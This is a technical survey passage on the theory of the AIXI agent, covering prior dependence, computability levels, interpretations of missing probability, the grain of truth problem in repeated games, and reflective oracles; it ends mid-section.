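Some smaller sets of computers do have stable frequencies, but the choice of set is arbitrary, since relabelling all the outputs in a computable way turns one suitable set into another. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate machine dependence must fail, because someone always has to decide which strings represent which objects. This is a good argument against a unique natural machine, but it doesn't rule out rejecting particular machines, such as the one with a million-bit string built in.

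Averaging over all machines doesn't avoid the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that averaging all universal priors, with any positive weights that a program can approximate from below, gives a universal prior, and that every universal prior is such an average for some choice of weights. The theorem concerns sequences, but the same construction should work for environments, and the averages would then include the dogmatic priors.

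Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a reference machine can each run the other's programs after a short header. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. It also fails to exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies such as "always choose A". One header is 4 bits long for ε = 0.1, and the length of the other depends, apart from a constant, on the complexity of the policy π and ε.

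*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one machine and translate programs to it from their preferred languages. That would fix the constants in the theorems, but it wouldn't ensure that an agent using the machine explores. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts only predictions that hold for every universal machine, for example that another 1 will probably follow a long run of 1s. The same rule would recommend no policy for AIXI with a finite lifetime, since no policy is optimal under every universal prior.

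### Symmetric machines

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) offers one answer to the question about desirable properties. It lets rewards range from −1 to 1 and requires an environment's complexity to stay the same when the sign of every reward is flipped. With a suitable encoding, any universal machine can be adapted to meet this requirement by starting each program with a keyword, POS or NEG, where NEG flips the rewards.

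On such a machine, an agent that ignores its rewards has an intelligence of exactly 0, because it loses in the flipped environment whatever it gains by luck in the original. An agent that does nothing can therefore no longer score close to the maximum.

Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, show that the symmetry requirement, that reversing an agent's goals reverses the sign of its score, is equivalent to a seemingly weaker one. The weaker requirement is that every agent whose behaviour doesn't change when rewards flip sign scores 0. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to act as π or as π with its goals reversed is one such agent, so it scores 0. Its score is also the average of the scores of π and the reversed π, so one must be the negative of the other. The equivalence gives some support to the symmetry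 requirement, though Alexander and colleagues describe intrinsically desirable properties of machines as elusive.

The symmetry requirement still allows dogmatic priors. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0, now the middle of the scale, forever after the first deviation from "always choose A". If the mixture that this environment copies is symmetric, flipping all the rewards leaves the environment unchanged, so the requirement does not limit its weight. An agent that expects more than ε from A still never tries B.

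Alexander and Hutter also describe machines that treat all actions alike. The agent prefers no action at first, but it can get stuck on the one it happens to try. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to an environment where leaving action A leads to hell and one where leaving action B does. If the agent takes A and is rewarded, it can rule out the hell for leaving B, but not the hell for leaving A.

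### Exploration and relative optimality

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which makes the agent start collecting reward before it knows much. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of a bad prior, and suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy. Leike's version of the self-optimising theorem supports this explanation, since it shows that a Bayes-optimal agent can become asymptotically optimal if it learns from the history of another policy that explores enough.

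But exploration is as risky here as in any environment with traps. If ν is the true environment, the agent loses all its future reward the first time it deviates.

One can also accept the dependence on the choice of machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AIXI optimal only in expectation under its prior. Alexander and Hutter see the dependence as an advantage, because one could measure chess ability by choosing a machine on which chess environments have short programs. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that all of its non-trivial optimality results depend on the machine.

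This position is consistent, but it makes "Bayes-optimal for a universal prior" a very weak description of an agent. With a finite lifetime, every policy fits that description. To predict what AIXI would do, we have to know its prior in detail. Leike and Hutter's theorems prove that bad universal priors exist, but they don't show how common such priors are or how AIXI would behave with the prior from an ordinary programming language.

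## How uncomputable the Bayes-optimal agent is, 2015 to 2025

No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter (2017) found that a program can approximate an agent almost as good as AIXI. This works only if value is defined the right way for environments that may stop producing percepts. Their paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, combines two of their papers from 2015.

### Counting quantifiers

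The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how often the quantifiers "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. "Does program n halt?" has one quantifier, because it means "Is there a k such that n halts within k steps?", and a program can check any particular k. "Does program n print forever?" has two, because it means "For every m, is there a k such that n prints at least m symbols within k steps?"

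| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | A program can decide it | Does program n halt within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ₁ | There is a k … | Does program n ever halt? |
| Π₁ | For every k … | Does program n run forever? |
| Σ₂ | There is an m such that for every k … | Does program n print only finitely many symbols? |
| Π₂ | For every m there is a k … | Does program n print infinitely many symbols? |

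A question is Δ₂ if it has both Σ₂ and Π₂ forms, and higher levels are defined in the same way. A program with a halting oracle can decide exactly the Δ₂ questions.

To classify a function such as M, we ask whether its value at x exceeds a given fraction q. Lower semicomputable functions are Σ₁, because a program can compute increasing lower bounds that converge to the value, and the value exceeds q exactly when one of those bounds does.

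Limit computable functions are Δ₂. Suppose a program keeps guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question and eventually settles on the right one. The answer is yes exactly when there is a step after which every guess is yes, which is a Σ₂ form, and also exactly when for every step there is a later one at which the guess is yes, which is a Π₂ form. Conversely, every Δ₂ question has a program whose guesses settle on the right answer, so Δ₂ is the highest level whose questions an ordinary program can answer in the limit.

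### Solomonoff's prior in the hierarchy

Leike and Hutter placed four versions of Solomonoff's prior in the hierarchy. The measure mixture in the table counts only the programs that never stop printing.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next symbols |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ | Δ₂ |
| Normalised M | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
| Measure mixture | Π₂ | Δ₃ |
| Normalised measure mixture | Δ₃ | Δ₃ |

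M's forecasts are no lower than Δ₂ in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter give a short proof, due to Sterkenburg, that no program can compute rising lower bounds that converge to them. Suppose one could. Then, starting from any string, a program could search for a continuation after which the forecast for a 1 is above 1/2, and append a 0. The search always succeeds, because a long enough run of 1s is such a continuation. Repeating this gives a computable sequence, so M's probability for the next symbol must converge to 1 along it. But M gives each of the infinitely many appended 0s a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction.

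The measure mixture is harder to approximate because doing so requires knowing which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that has a special program for each number n. The program prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then another zero each time it confirms one more case of a Π₂ statement about n, so it prints forever only if the statement is true. The machine runs every other program in two versions, one with all output bits flipped, and together these versions add equal probability to 1110 and 0001. The measure mixture therefore gives 1110 exactly 1/16 more probability than 0001 if the statement about n = 2 is true, and the same probability if it is false. A program that could approximate the measure mixture could settle every Π₂ question in the limit, which is impossible. Leike and Hutter leave open whether the result holds for every universal machine.

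### Exact ties between actions

The best value an agent can expect after a history h is a ratio. The numerator sums the weighted rewards of possible futures, each multiplied by the joint probability of that future and h, and the denominator includes the probability of h. Because rewards are never negative, a program can compute rising lower bounds on both. The ratio is therefore limit computable, like M's forecasts.

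Choosing the best action can be harder than computing the values. Suppose the environment is a computable measure that the agent knows. A program can then compute each action's value to any precision by ignoring rewards beyond the effective horizon. If action A is worth 0.60 and action B is worth 0.61, a precision of 0.001 is enough to tell them apart. If both are worth exactly 0.6, no precision is enough to rule out a tiny difference. The program can still guess A and switch to B if it finds that B is better. It switches at most once, so an exactly optimal policy is limit computable.

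That method fails for AIXI, because a program can't compute AIXI's values to a known precision. Suppose action B is worth 0.6 and the program's estimates of action A's value are 0.6 − 1, 0.6 + 1/2, 0.6 − 1/3, 0.6 + 1/4 and so on. The estimates converge to 0.6, but the action that looks better changes at every step, so the guesses never settle. With a halting oracle, a program could compute the values to any precision and use the same method. This puts AIXI's exactly optimal policy at Δ₃ or below.

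Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which recognising ties is as hard as any Π₂ question. In a version of their example, action β gives a reward of 1 forever. Action α does the same if program n prints at least i symbols, and otherwise the percepts stop. The agent doesn't know i, which takes the values 0, 1, 2, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … If the program prints only 10 symbols, α is worth 1/2,048 less than β, but if it prints forever, the actions tie. An optimal agent that prefers α in ties therefore takes α exactly when program n prints forever.

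The difficulty of computing an optimal policy depends on the rule for breaking ties between actions. In this environment, an agent that always takes β is also optimal, and its policy is trivial to compute. Later work on reflective oracles breaks ties by randomising.

### Settling for almost optimal

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best possible. Such a policy doesn't have to detect ties. An algorithm can compute its actions in the limit by keeping the current guess until another action has a higher estimated value by some fixed margin. In the example above, a margin of 0.01 stops the switching once the estimates of A stay within 0.01 of 0.6. Losses at successive time steps of the agent's life can add up, but their total stays below ε if the margin shrinks quickly enough from one step to the next.

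The table gives Leike and Hutter's results for the recursive value function, which this report has used so far with discounting. "Π₂-hard" means that a program with access to the policy could answer every Π₂ question, and the other hardness terms are defined in the same way.

| Agent, recursive value | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, a computable measure | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
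| Knows its environment, a lower semicomputable semimeasure | Δ₃; Π₂-hard in some environments | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard in some environments |
| AIXI | Δ₃; Σ₁-hard for some universal machines | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard for some universal machines |

An ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine, even with an infinite horizon. The tolerance ε can also shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, and the agent's value then converges to AIXI's.

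An exactly optimal AIXI is never computable. If it were, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. By on-policy value convergence, AIXI's estimate of its own value would go to zero in this environment. But deviating always has a value of at least the environment's prior weight, so AIXI would eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

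For some universal machines, even an ε-optimal AIXI is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter adapt the dogmatic prior to give a posterior weight of 0.8 to an environment that copies the universal mixture until the agent observes a signal encoding a number n. After that, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever, while action β gives 1 forever if program n halts and otherwise ends the interaction. The better action's value is higher by at least 0.2, so an agent within 1/9 of the optimum always chooses correctly, and its choices reveal which programs halt.

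The upper and lower bounds for exactly optimal AIXI don't meet. Leike and Hutter write in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable. But a Σ₁-hard policy can still be limit computable (Δ₂), so their theorems don't rule out a limit computable AIXI with the recursive value function. Adding the environment that has the hard ties to AIXI's prior wouldn't close the gap, because the other environments in the mixture could break those ties. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right actions for those histories, and exactly optimal AIXI would be limit computable.

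The same approach gives a limit computable agent that explores enough. BayesExp, which adds phases of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent, is at Δ₃ or below, and Leike and Hutter don't expect it to be limit computable. They replace its reward-seeking policy at step t with one within 2⁻ᵗ of optimal, and its exploring policy with one within half the exploration threshold. The resulting agent is still weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows slowly enough.

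Limit computability is still a weak guarantee for an agent, because the agent has to act after a finite time without knowing whether the program's output will change again.

### Rewards that count only if the agent survives

Hutter's original formula for AIXI multiplies the total reward over a lifetime of m steps by the probability of the whole percept sequence. Extending this to an infinite lifetime gives the iterative value function W. The recursive value function V instead multiplies each reward by the probability that the interaction lasts until that reward arrives. Before normalisation by the discount weights, they are

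V = Σₖ Σ γₖrₖ · ν(e₁…eₖ ‖ a₁…aₖ)

W = lim Σ (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ), as m → ∞

The inner sum in V and the sum in W are over percept sequences. If the environment is a measure, every interaction lasts forever and V equals W. If it is a semimeasure, W counts rewards only from interactions that never end.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which this leads to a bad choice. Action α gives a reward of 1, after which the percepts stop. Action β gives a reward of, say, 0.01 and then 0 forever. An agent that maximises W takes β because α has an iterative value of 0, and so gives up 99 per cent of the available reward.

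W is also harder to compute. V's partial sums never fall as m grows, because later rewards can only add to them, but W's can fall, because a longer horizon excludes more interactions. In the example, α contributes γ₁ when m = 1 and nothing when m = 2. Computing lower bounds for each m therefore doesn't give lower bounds on W, and exactly optimal and ε-optimal policies can both be one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than they are for V.

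| Agent, iterative value | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, a computable measure | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| Knows its environment, a lower semicomputable semimeasure | Δ₄; Σ₃-hard in some environments | Δ₃; Π₂-hard in some environments |
| AIXI | Δ₄; Π₂-hard for some universal machines | Δ₃; Π₂-hard for some universal machines |

For the iterative agent, the lower bounds show that AIXI is not limit computable for some universal machines, even if it only has to be ε-optimal. The extra level in the arithmetical hierarchy comes from the infinite horizon. With a fixed lifetime m, the iterative agent has the same upper bounds as the recursive one.

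### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what follows if the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. After history h and action a, that chance is

1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

They prove that replacing the missing probability with an explicit death state, in which the agent receives a reward of 0 forever, does not change the value of any policy. An agent can thus behave as if death were worth 0 even though its model does not represent death.

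Because the value of death is fixed at 0, adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent does. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 forever and another ends the interaction. The agent chooses the first, since 0.5 is more than 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the first action is worth −0.5 and death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. With an explicit death state, the subtraction would also lower the reward for death to −1, and the agent's choice wouldn't change. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they note that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

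AIXI also becomes more confident that it is safe the more danger it survives. Suppose it initially gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one carries a 10 per cent chance of death at each step. If it survives 50 steps, the dangerous environment's weight falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1/194, of the safe one's, whichever environment it is actually in. This happens because the agent can't observe its own death, the only event that would favour the dangerous environment.

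Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death goes to zero along the actions it takes, even in a dangerous environment. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many steps, and an agent facing a constant 10 per cent risk of death at each step has no chance of surviving that long, but the weights start shifting at the first step. The theorem doesn't apply to dangers the agent avoids. For example, if AIXI never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

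Missing probability can also mislead agents that seek information instead of reward. In an example by Leike and Hutter, there are two equally likely environments. After action α, each produces a percept only 10 per cent of the time, and the percept differs between the two. After action β, both produce the same percept half the time. Only α distinguishes the environments, but an agent that maximises the entropy of its next percept without normalising the probabilities gives α a score of 0.432 and β a score of 0.5. After normalisation, α scores 1 and β scores 0.

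### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as ignorance about how the interaction continues. The semimeasure then stands for a credal set, which contains every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. If the symbols 0 and 1 each have probability 1/4 and the remaining 1/2 is missing, the credal set allows any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 for 0.

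To choose between policies, Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which can assign a number to any history. If the missing probability means death, u also needs a value for each history that ends. The value of a policy is then the ordinary expected utility

V = ∫ u dP

where P includes the probability that the interaction stops after each finite history. If the missing probability means ignorance, the value is a Choquet integral, a kind of expectation for probabilities that don't add up. For non-negative utilities it is

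V = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b from 0 to infinity

Here ν is the semimeasure that the policy and the environment produce together. Missing probability counts towards the event u ≥ b only if every possible continuation has a utility of at least b. The integral equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the credal set, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't predict.

Assuming that bets pay nothing if the agent dies, a bet in the example with 0 and 1 that pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 is worth 1/4 under both interpretations. A bet that pays 1 whichever symbol appears is worth 1/2 if the missing probability means death, but 1 if it means ignorance, because the agent is then sure that some symbol will appear.

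For sums of discounted rewards, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values agree if the set of possible rewards is finite, contains 0 and has no negative members. The worst continuation then gives 0 forever, just like death. Otherwise they can differ. In the perilous environment, where the risky action gives 1 but loses its percept half the time, the death interpretation favours playing safe, by 1/2 to 1/3. If a missing percept means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 0.5, the value v of always taking the risk at γ = 1/2 satisfies

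v = ½(½ · 1 + ½v) + ½ · 0.5

which gives v = 2/3. The agent now prefers the risk, because even the worst continuation is as good as playing safe.

If missing probability means ignorance, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, because the value of the worst continuation shifts too. The agent that preferred death to a reward of −0.5 would then keep accepting −0.5, since a missing percept could mean a reward of −1 forever.

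Wyeth and Hutter also show that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function, meaning one for which events far enough in the future make little difference. If such a function is non-negative and lower semicomputable, the optimal Choquet value in a lower semicomputable environment is lower semicomputable too. Under the death interpretation, the value generally isn't lower semicomputable if rewards can be negative, because a program's estimate of the value falls as its estimate of the probability of a negative reward rises.

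This advantage doesn't directly yield a better approximation of AIXI. Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal agent only needs values to be limit computable, and conditioning on a history often destroys lower semicomputability anyway. Wyeth and Hutter avoid dividing by the probability of the history, a step that doesn't affect which policy is best.

The death interpretation allows some preferences that no Choquet integral can express. For example, an agent might value a particular ending more than any way of continuing, but the Choquet integral always gives a finite history the utility of its worst continuation. However, a model of mortal danger doesn't need missing probability, because by Martin and colleagues' theorem, an ordinary measure with a death state can represent the same danger. This favours the ignorance interpretation for the probability that AIXI's prior loses merely because some programs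 stop printing.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise the probabilities instead, but know of no canonical one.

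## The grain of truth problem in game theory, 1993 to 2009

AIXI treats everything outside itself as its environment, including other agents. If one of those agents is also Bayesian, each has to predict an opponent that is trying to predict it. Economists studying repeated games met this difficulty when they asked whether Bayesian players can have consistent beliefs about one another.

In a repeated game, the same players choose actions simultaneously at every step, see what the others chose, and receive rewards that depend on everyone's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. Game theorists often assume that players are in equilibrium, and learning would be a good explanation of how they got there.

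### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who each know their own rewards, have a prior over the other players' policies, and play a best response to it. They proved that if every prior gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium. This positive probability is the grain of truth, and it can be as small as we like.

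The proof uses dominance. Suppose player 1's prior gives weight w to player 2's true policy. Player 1's belief is the mixture ζ of all the policies in the prior, so ζ gives every event at least w times its true probability. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then implies that player 1's forecasts for the entire future of the game merge with the true probabilities.

Each player now plays a best response to nearly correct forecasts, but this isn't quite an equilibrium, because the forecasts are only nearly correct about what actually happens. A player may cooperate forever because she wrongly believes that the other would punish a defection. She never defects, so she never finds out that she is wrong. Kalai and Lehrer solve this by changing the policies after histories that never occur, so that the other player really would punish her. The changed policies form an equilibrium with approximately the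 same play.

### The grain of truth property

The theorem gives no method for constructing such priors. One would like to choose a class of policies without knowing what the players will do, and give every member a positive weight. For this to work, the class must also contain the players' best responses. A class of policies has the grain of truth property if it contains a Bayes-optimal policy for each player with a prior over the class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with this property.

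Very small classes can have a grain of truth. In a Nash equilibrium, a class with one policy for each player is enough, but it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive weight. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that no other kind of belief would help. As in Putnam's argument, an opponent who always takes the action to which a forecasting rule assigns the lower probability makes the forecast wrong by at least 1/2 at every step.

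### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Kalai and Lehrer gave a simple class that works for the prisoner's dilemma. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) presents it with these rewards:

| Player's own reward | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 1/4 |

The policy gₜ cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The policy g_∞ never defects first. The class consists of all these policies.

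Suppose both players have cooperated so far. Once either defects, a player with a prior over this class expects the other to defect forever. The best reply is to defect forever too, which gives a reward of 1/4 instead of 0. Each player therefore only has to decide when to defect first.

Waiting one more step costs 1/4 now, whatever the other player does. The reward is 3/4 instead of 1 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of 1/4 if the other defects. The benefit comes at the next step. If the other player cooperates at both steps, defecting then brings 1, whereas after an earlier defection the player would have received only 1/4. Let C₂ be the probability that the other cooperates at both steps. Defecting one step later is better than defecting now if

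¾ · γ · C₂ > ¼, or C₂ > 1/(3γ)

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.37. If γ is below 1/3, no probability is high enough, and the player defects immediately.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* oversimplifies the best response by describing it as cooperating until the probability of an upcoming defection exceeds some constant. Waiting longer to defect can be better than defecting now, even when waiting one step is worse. For example, a player at step 9 might think that the other will defect first at step 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise never. C₂ is then only 0.2, so defecting now is better than defecting at step 10. But cooperating for as long as the other does has a value of 0.372, compared with 0.325 for defecting now. The player should defect at step 9 only if the probability that the other never defects first is below about 0.10.

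In general, if Cₖ is the probability that the other player cooperates for at least k more steps, with C₀ = 1, then extending the wait from k steps to k + 1 changes the expected discounted reward by

γᵏ · (¾γCₖ₊₂ − ¼Cₖ)

Defecting now is optimal exactly when these changes, added up from k = 0, never have a positive total, however long the wait.

Whatever the prior, the best response is to cooperate until some step and defect afterwards, or to defect earlier if the other player does. This response is one of the policies gₜ, so the class has the grain of truth property. Two Bayes-optimal players therefore converge to an equilibrium. Depending on their priors, they either cooperate forever or both defect from some step on.

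### Adding tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat cooperates at the first step and then copies the other player's last action. Adding this one policy to the class breaks the property, because a defection no longer has to end cooperation for good.

Suppose a player with γ = 0.9 gives probability 0.2 to tit-for-tat and 0.8 to g₁, which always defects. Cooperating at the first step, and continuing only if the other cooperates too, has a value of 0.33. Always defecting has a value of 0.265. The best plan has a value of 0.3415 and starts with defecting at the first step. If the other also defects, it is g₁, and the player keeps defecting. If the other cooperates, it is tit-for-tat, and the player switches to cooperating, which gives a reward of 0 at the second step and 3/4 at every later one.

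No policy in the enlarged class does this. Each gₜ defects forever once it starts, and tit-for-tat never defects first. Small positive weights on the rest of the class don't change the result. We could add the new policy too, but the players' responses to that larger class might not belong to it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

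### Nachbar's theorems

Nachbar proved that many natural classes fail in the same way. His argument is easiest to follow in Matching Pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Either player can secure an average of 1/2 by tossing their coin.

Suppose a class has the grain of truth property and player 1's best response is a deterministic policy s in the class. Let s′ be the policy for player 2 that computes what s would do and shows the opposite side. Since s′ is a trivial variant of s, a reasonable class that contains s should also contain s′. If player 2 follows s′, player 1 loses at every step. Because s′ has positive prior weight, player 1 learns to predict this and eventually expects to keep losing for a long time. Tossing a coin would be better, so s is not a best response.

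Randomising doesn't avoid the contradiction. A player who randomises optimally must be indifferent between the actions, so any deterministic policy that always picks one of them is also optimal. If the class contains such a policy, the argument applies to it.

The theorem therefore assumes that the players' classes of policies are diverse in a certain sense. The classes must be alike, apart from the names of the actions. They must contain the variants obtained by relabelling actions, and for each randomising policy they must contain a deterministic one that picks only actions the randomising policy might take. Limits on memory or program length usually produce such classes. An action is weakly dominant if it is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. In every game where neither player has such an action, no class that meets these conditions has the property if the players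 are sufficiently impatient. In Matching Pennies and several other games, no such class has the property for any discount factor.

For example, suppose each player believes that the other's policy belongs to a class of three: always show heads, always show tails, or always toss a fair coin. One best response for player 1 is to copy player 2's first action forever, and one for player 2 is to show the opposite of player 1's first action forever. Neither of these policies is in the class. If both players follow them, one player loses at every step from the second on. The loser has seen the winner change sides once, which rules out both constant policies, so the loser becomes wrongly certain that the winner is tossing a coin.

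The class of all computable deterministic policies does not solve the problem either. It is countable, so a prior can give every policy in it positive probability, but no best response to such a prior is computable. With a computable prior, a program can find a nearly optimal response, but the prior must leave out some computable policies. If the policies it includes form a diverse class, the nearly optimal response is not among them.

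*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) showed that letting players randomise and settle for nearly optimal policies doesn't solve the grain of truth problem in general. Nachbar requires the deterministic version of a randomising policy to pick only actions whose probability under that policy is above a fixed level. If the randomising policy is nearly optimal, so is the deterministic version, with a larger but still controlled error. Nachbar calls the policy that defeats a given policy its evil twin.

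These theorems don't apply to the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is a dominant action. The class of policies gₜ also isn't diverse in Nachbar's sense, since swapping the names of the two actions produces policies outside it. In other games, a class with the property has to violate one of the diversity conditions. It could, for example, contain randomising best responses without their deterministic versions.

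Players may also not need to predict every policy in the class. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that convergence to equilibrium only requires players to learn to predict optimal play. He shows that a modified requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar considered, including coordination games.

### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's results depend on what a reasonable class should contain. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumption about priors, or even about whether players use Bayes' rule. They assume instead that each player knows only their own rewards. Before a game such as Matching Pennies begins, nature adds a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each reward. Players learn only from observed actions and always play exactly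 optimally given their forecasts.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all rewards at least one player never learns to predict the other. The average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't go to zero, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the next reward. If player 1 is certain to show heads and player 2 predicts this, player 2 shows tails. But if player 1 predicts that, player 1 shows tails instead. Both forecasts can therefore be accurate only if someone randomises, and an optimal player randomises only when exactly indifferent. Suppose player 2 expects heads with probability 0.127. She is indifferent only if

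0.127a + 0.873b = 0.127c + 0.873d

where a and b are her rewards for showing heads, and c and d her rewards for showing tails. Rewards drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this equation with probability zero. Her forecasts depend on the history but not on the random part of her rewards, and there are only countably many finite histories. The probability that she is ever indifferent is therefore zero.

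Foster and Young rule out the alternative that patient players follow a complicated deterministic plan that both can predict. Their argument relies on the players' rewards adding up to almost zero. If both players forecast well for long enough, neither can expect to do much better than by tossing a coin. But if one player were nearly certain to take a particular action, the other could exploit this and do better. So both have to keep randomising for many steps in a row, which again requires them to be exactly indifferent between actions, and this has probability zero.

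Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that at least one player's prior lacks a grain of truth. The result doesn't apply when the rewards are known and fixed, because players can then be exactly indifferent between actions. In ordinary Matching Pennies, for example, each player can toss a coin and correctly predict that the other will too.

The theorem also allows the players' average behaviour to look like an equilibrium. When Matching Pennies is played by fictitious play, each player predicts that the other will show heads with a probability equal to its past frequency, and chooses the best response to that forecast. The long-run frequencies converge to one half, even though the forecasts of the next action stay poor. The theorem also depends on exact optimality. Foster and Young's later paper, *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, considers players who are only almost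 optimal and who replace a hypothesis about their opponents when it fails a statistical test. Such players can be near equilibrium most of the time, but they don't update by Bayes' rule.

### AIXI is not in its own class

AIXI's prior covers all lower semicomputable environments, which include every computable opponent in a computable game. But AIXI is not computable, so this class generally doesn't include environments that contain another AIXI.

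To see this, suppose two AIXI agents interact, and each one's actions determine the other's percepts, including the rewards. The second agent is then part of the first's environment. If this environment were lower semicomputable, it would also be estimable, because it always returns a percept and its probabilities therefore sum to 1. The second agent is deterministic, so each probability is 0 or 1, and a program could find the agent's next action, for any percepts the first agent might send, by estimating the probabilities to within 0.1. The second agent's policy would then be computable, which contradicts Leike and Hutter's proof that an exactly optimal AIXI is never computable.

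The proof that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy doesn't apply without a positive weight on the true environment. Two AIXI agents might still learn to predict each other in a particular game, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

Enlarging the class to all environments that a program with a halting oracle can compute leads to the same problem. The new prior includes opponents that are almost optimal versions of the original AIXI, because those are limit computable. But Putnam's argument also works for programs with an oracle, so no such program can compute the new mixture or an agent that is exactly optimal for it.

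*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists the grain of truth problem among the open questions about AIXI's optimality. The known solutions at the time were toy classes like the one for the prisoner's dilemma, and a general solution did not appear until 2016.

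## Reflective oracles, 2015 to 2016

The 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem relies on a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle. A halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, so it doesn't help two agents that both use one to predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) described the new oracle, which avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

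### Programs that simulate each other

Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its program, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses heads or tails. The economist Ken Binmore observed in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while playing the game itself.

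No other method could make both players' predictions perfect. As in Foster and Young's argument, both can be right only if at least one player randomises, and these programs are deterministic.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why more powerful deterministic oracles don't solve the problem. Programs with a stronger oracle can compute the old mixture's forecasts, but they also define a larger class, and they can't compute the mixture that dominates it.

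Game theory avoids the contradiction in Matching Pennies by letting players choose at random. Fallenstein's post *Topological truth predicates* (2014) applied the same idea to statements in set theory. In a comment on that post, Paul Christiano suggested a version for programs, which he had discussed with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Jessica Taylor that April.

### What the oracle has to answer

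A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The program can toss coins and call the oracle, and it outputs 0 or 1 unless it runs forever. The question is roughly "Does T output 1 on input x with probability above p?" An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every question:

- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle always answers yes.
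- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle always answers no.

For a program that is certain to halt, the oracle must therefore answer correctly whenever the probability of a 1 differs from p. If they are equal, it may answer yes or no, or randomise in any proportion. For example, if such a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer yes for p = 0.29 and no for p = 0.31, and may give either answer for p = 0.3.

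The oracle randomises afresh on every call, even if the question is the same. Otherwise, a player in Matching Pennies could repeat the opponent's call, learn which side of the coin the opponent was about to show, and win every time.

### A program that does the opposite

The definition has to cope with programs designed to prove the oracle wrong. Let T ask whether T itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own source code.)

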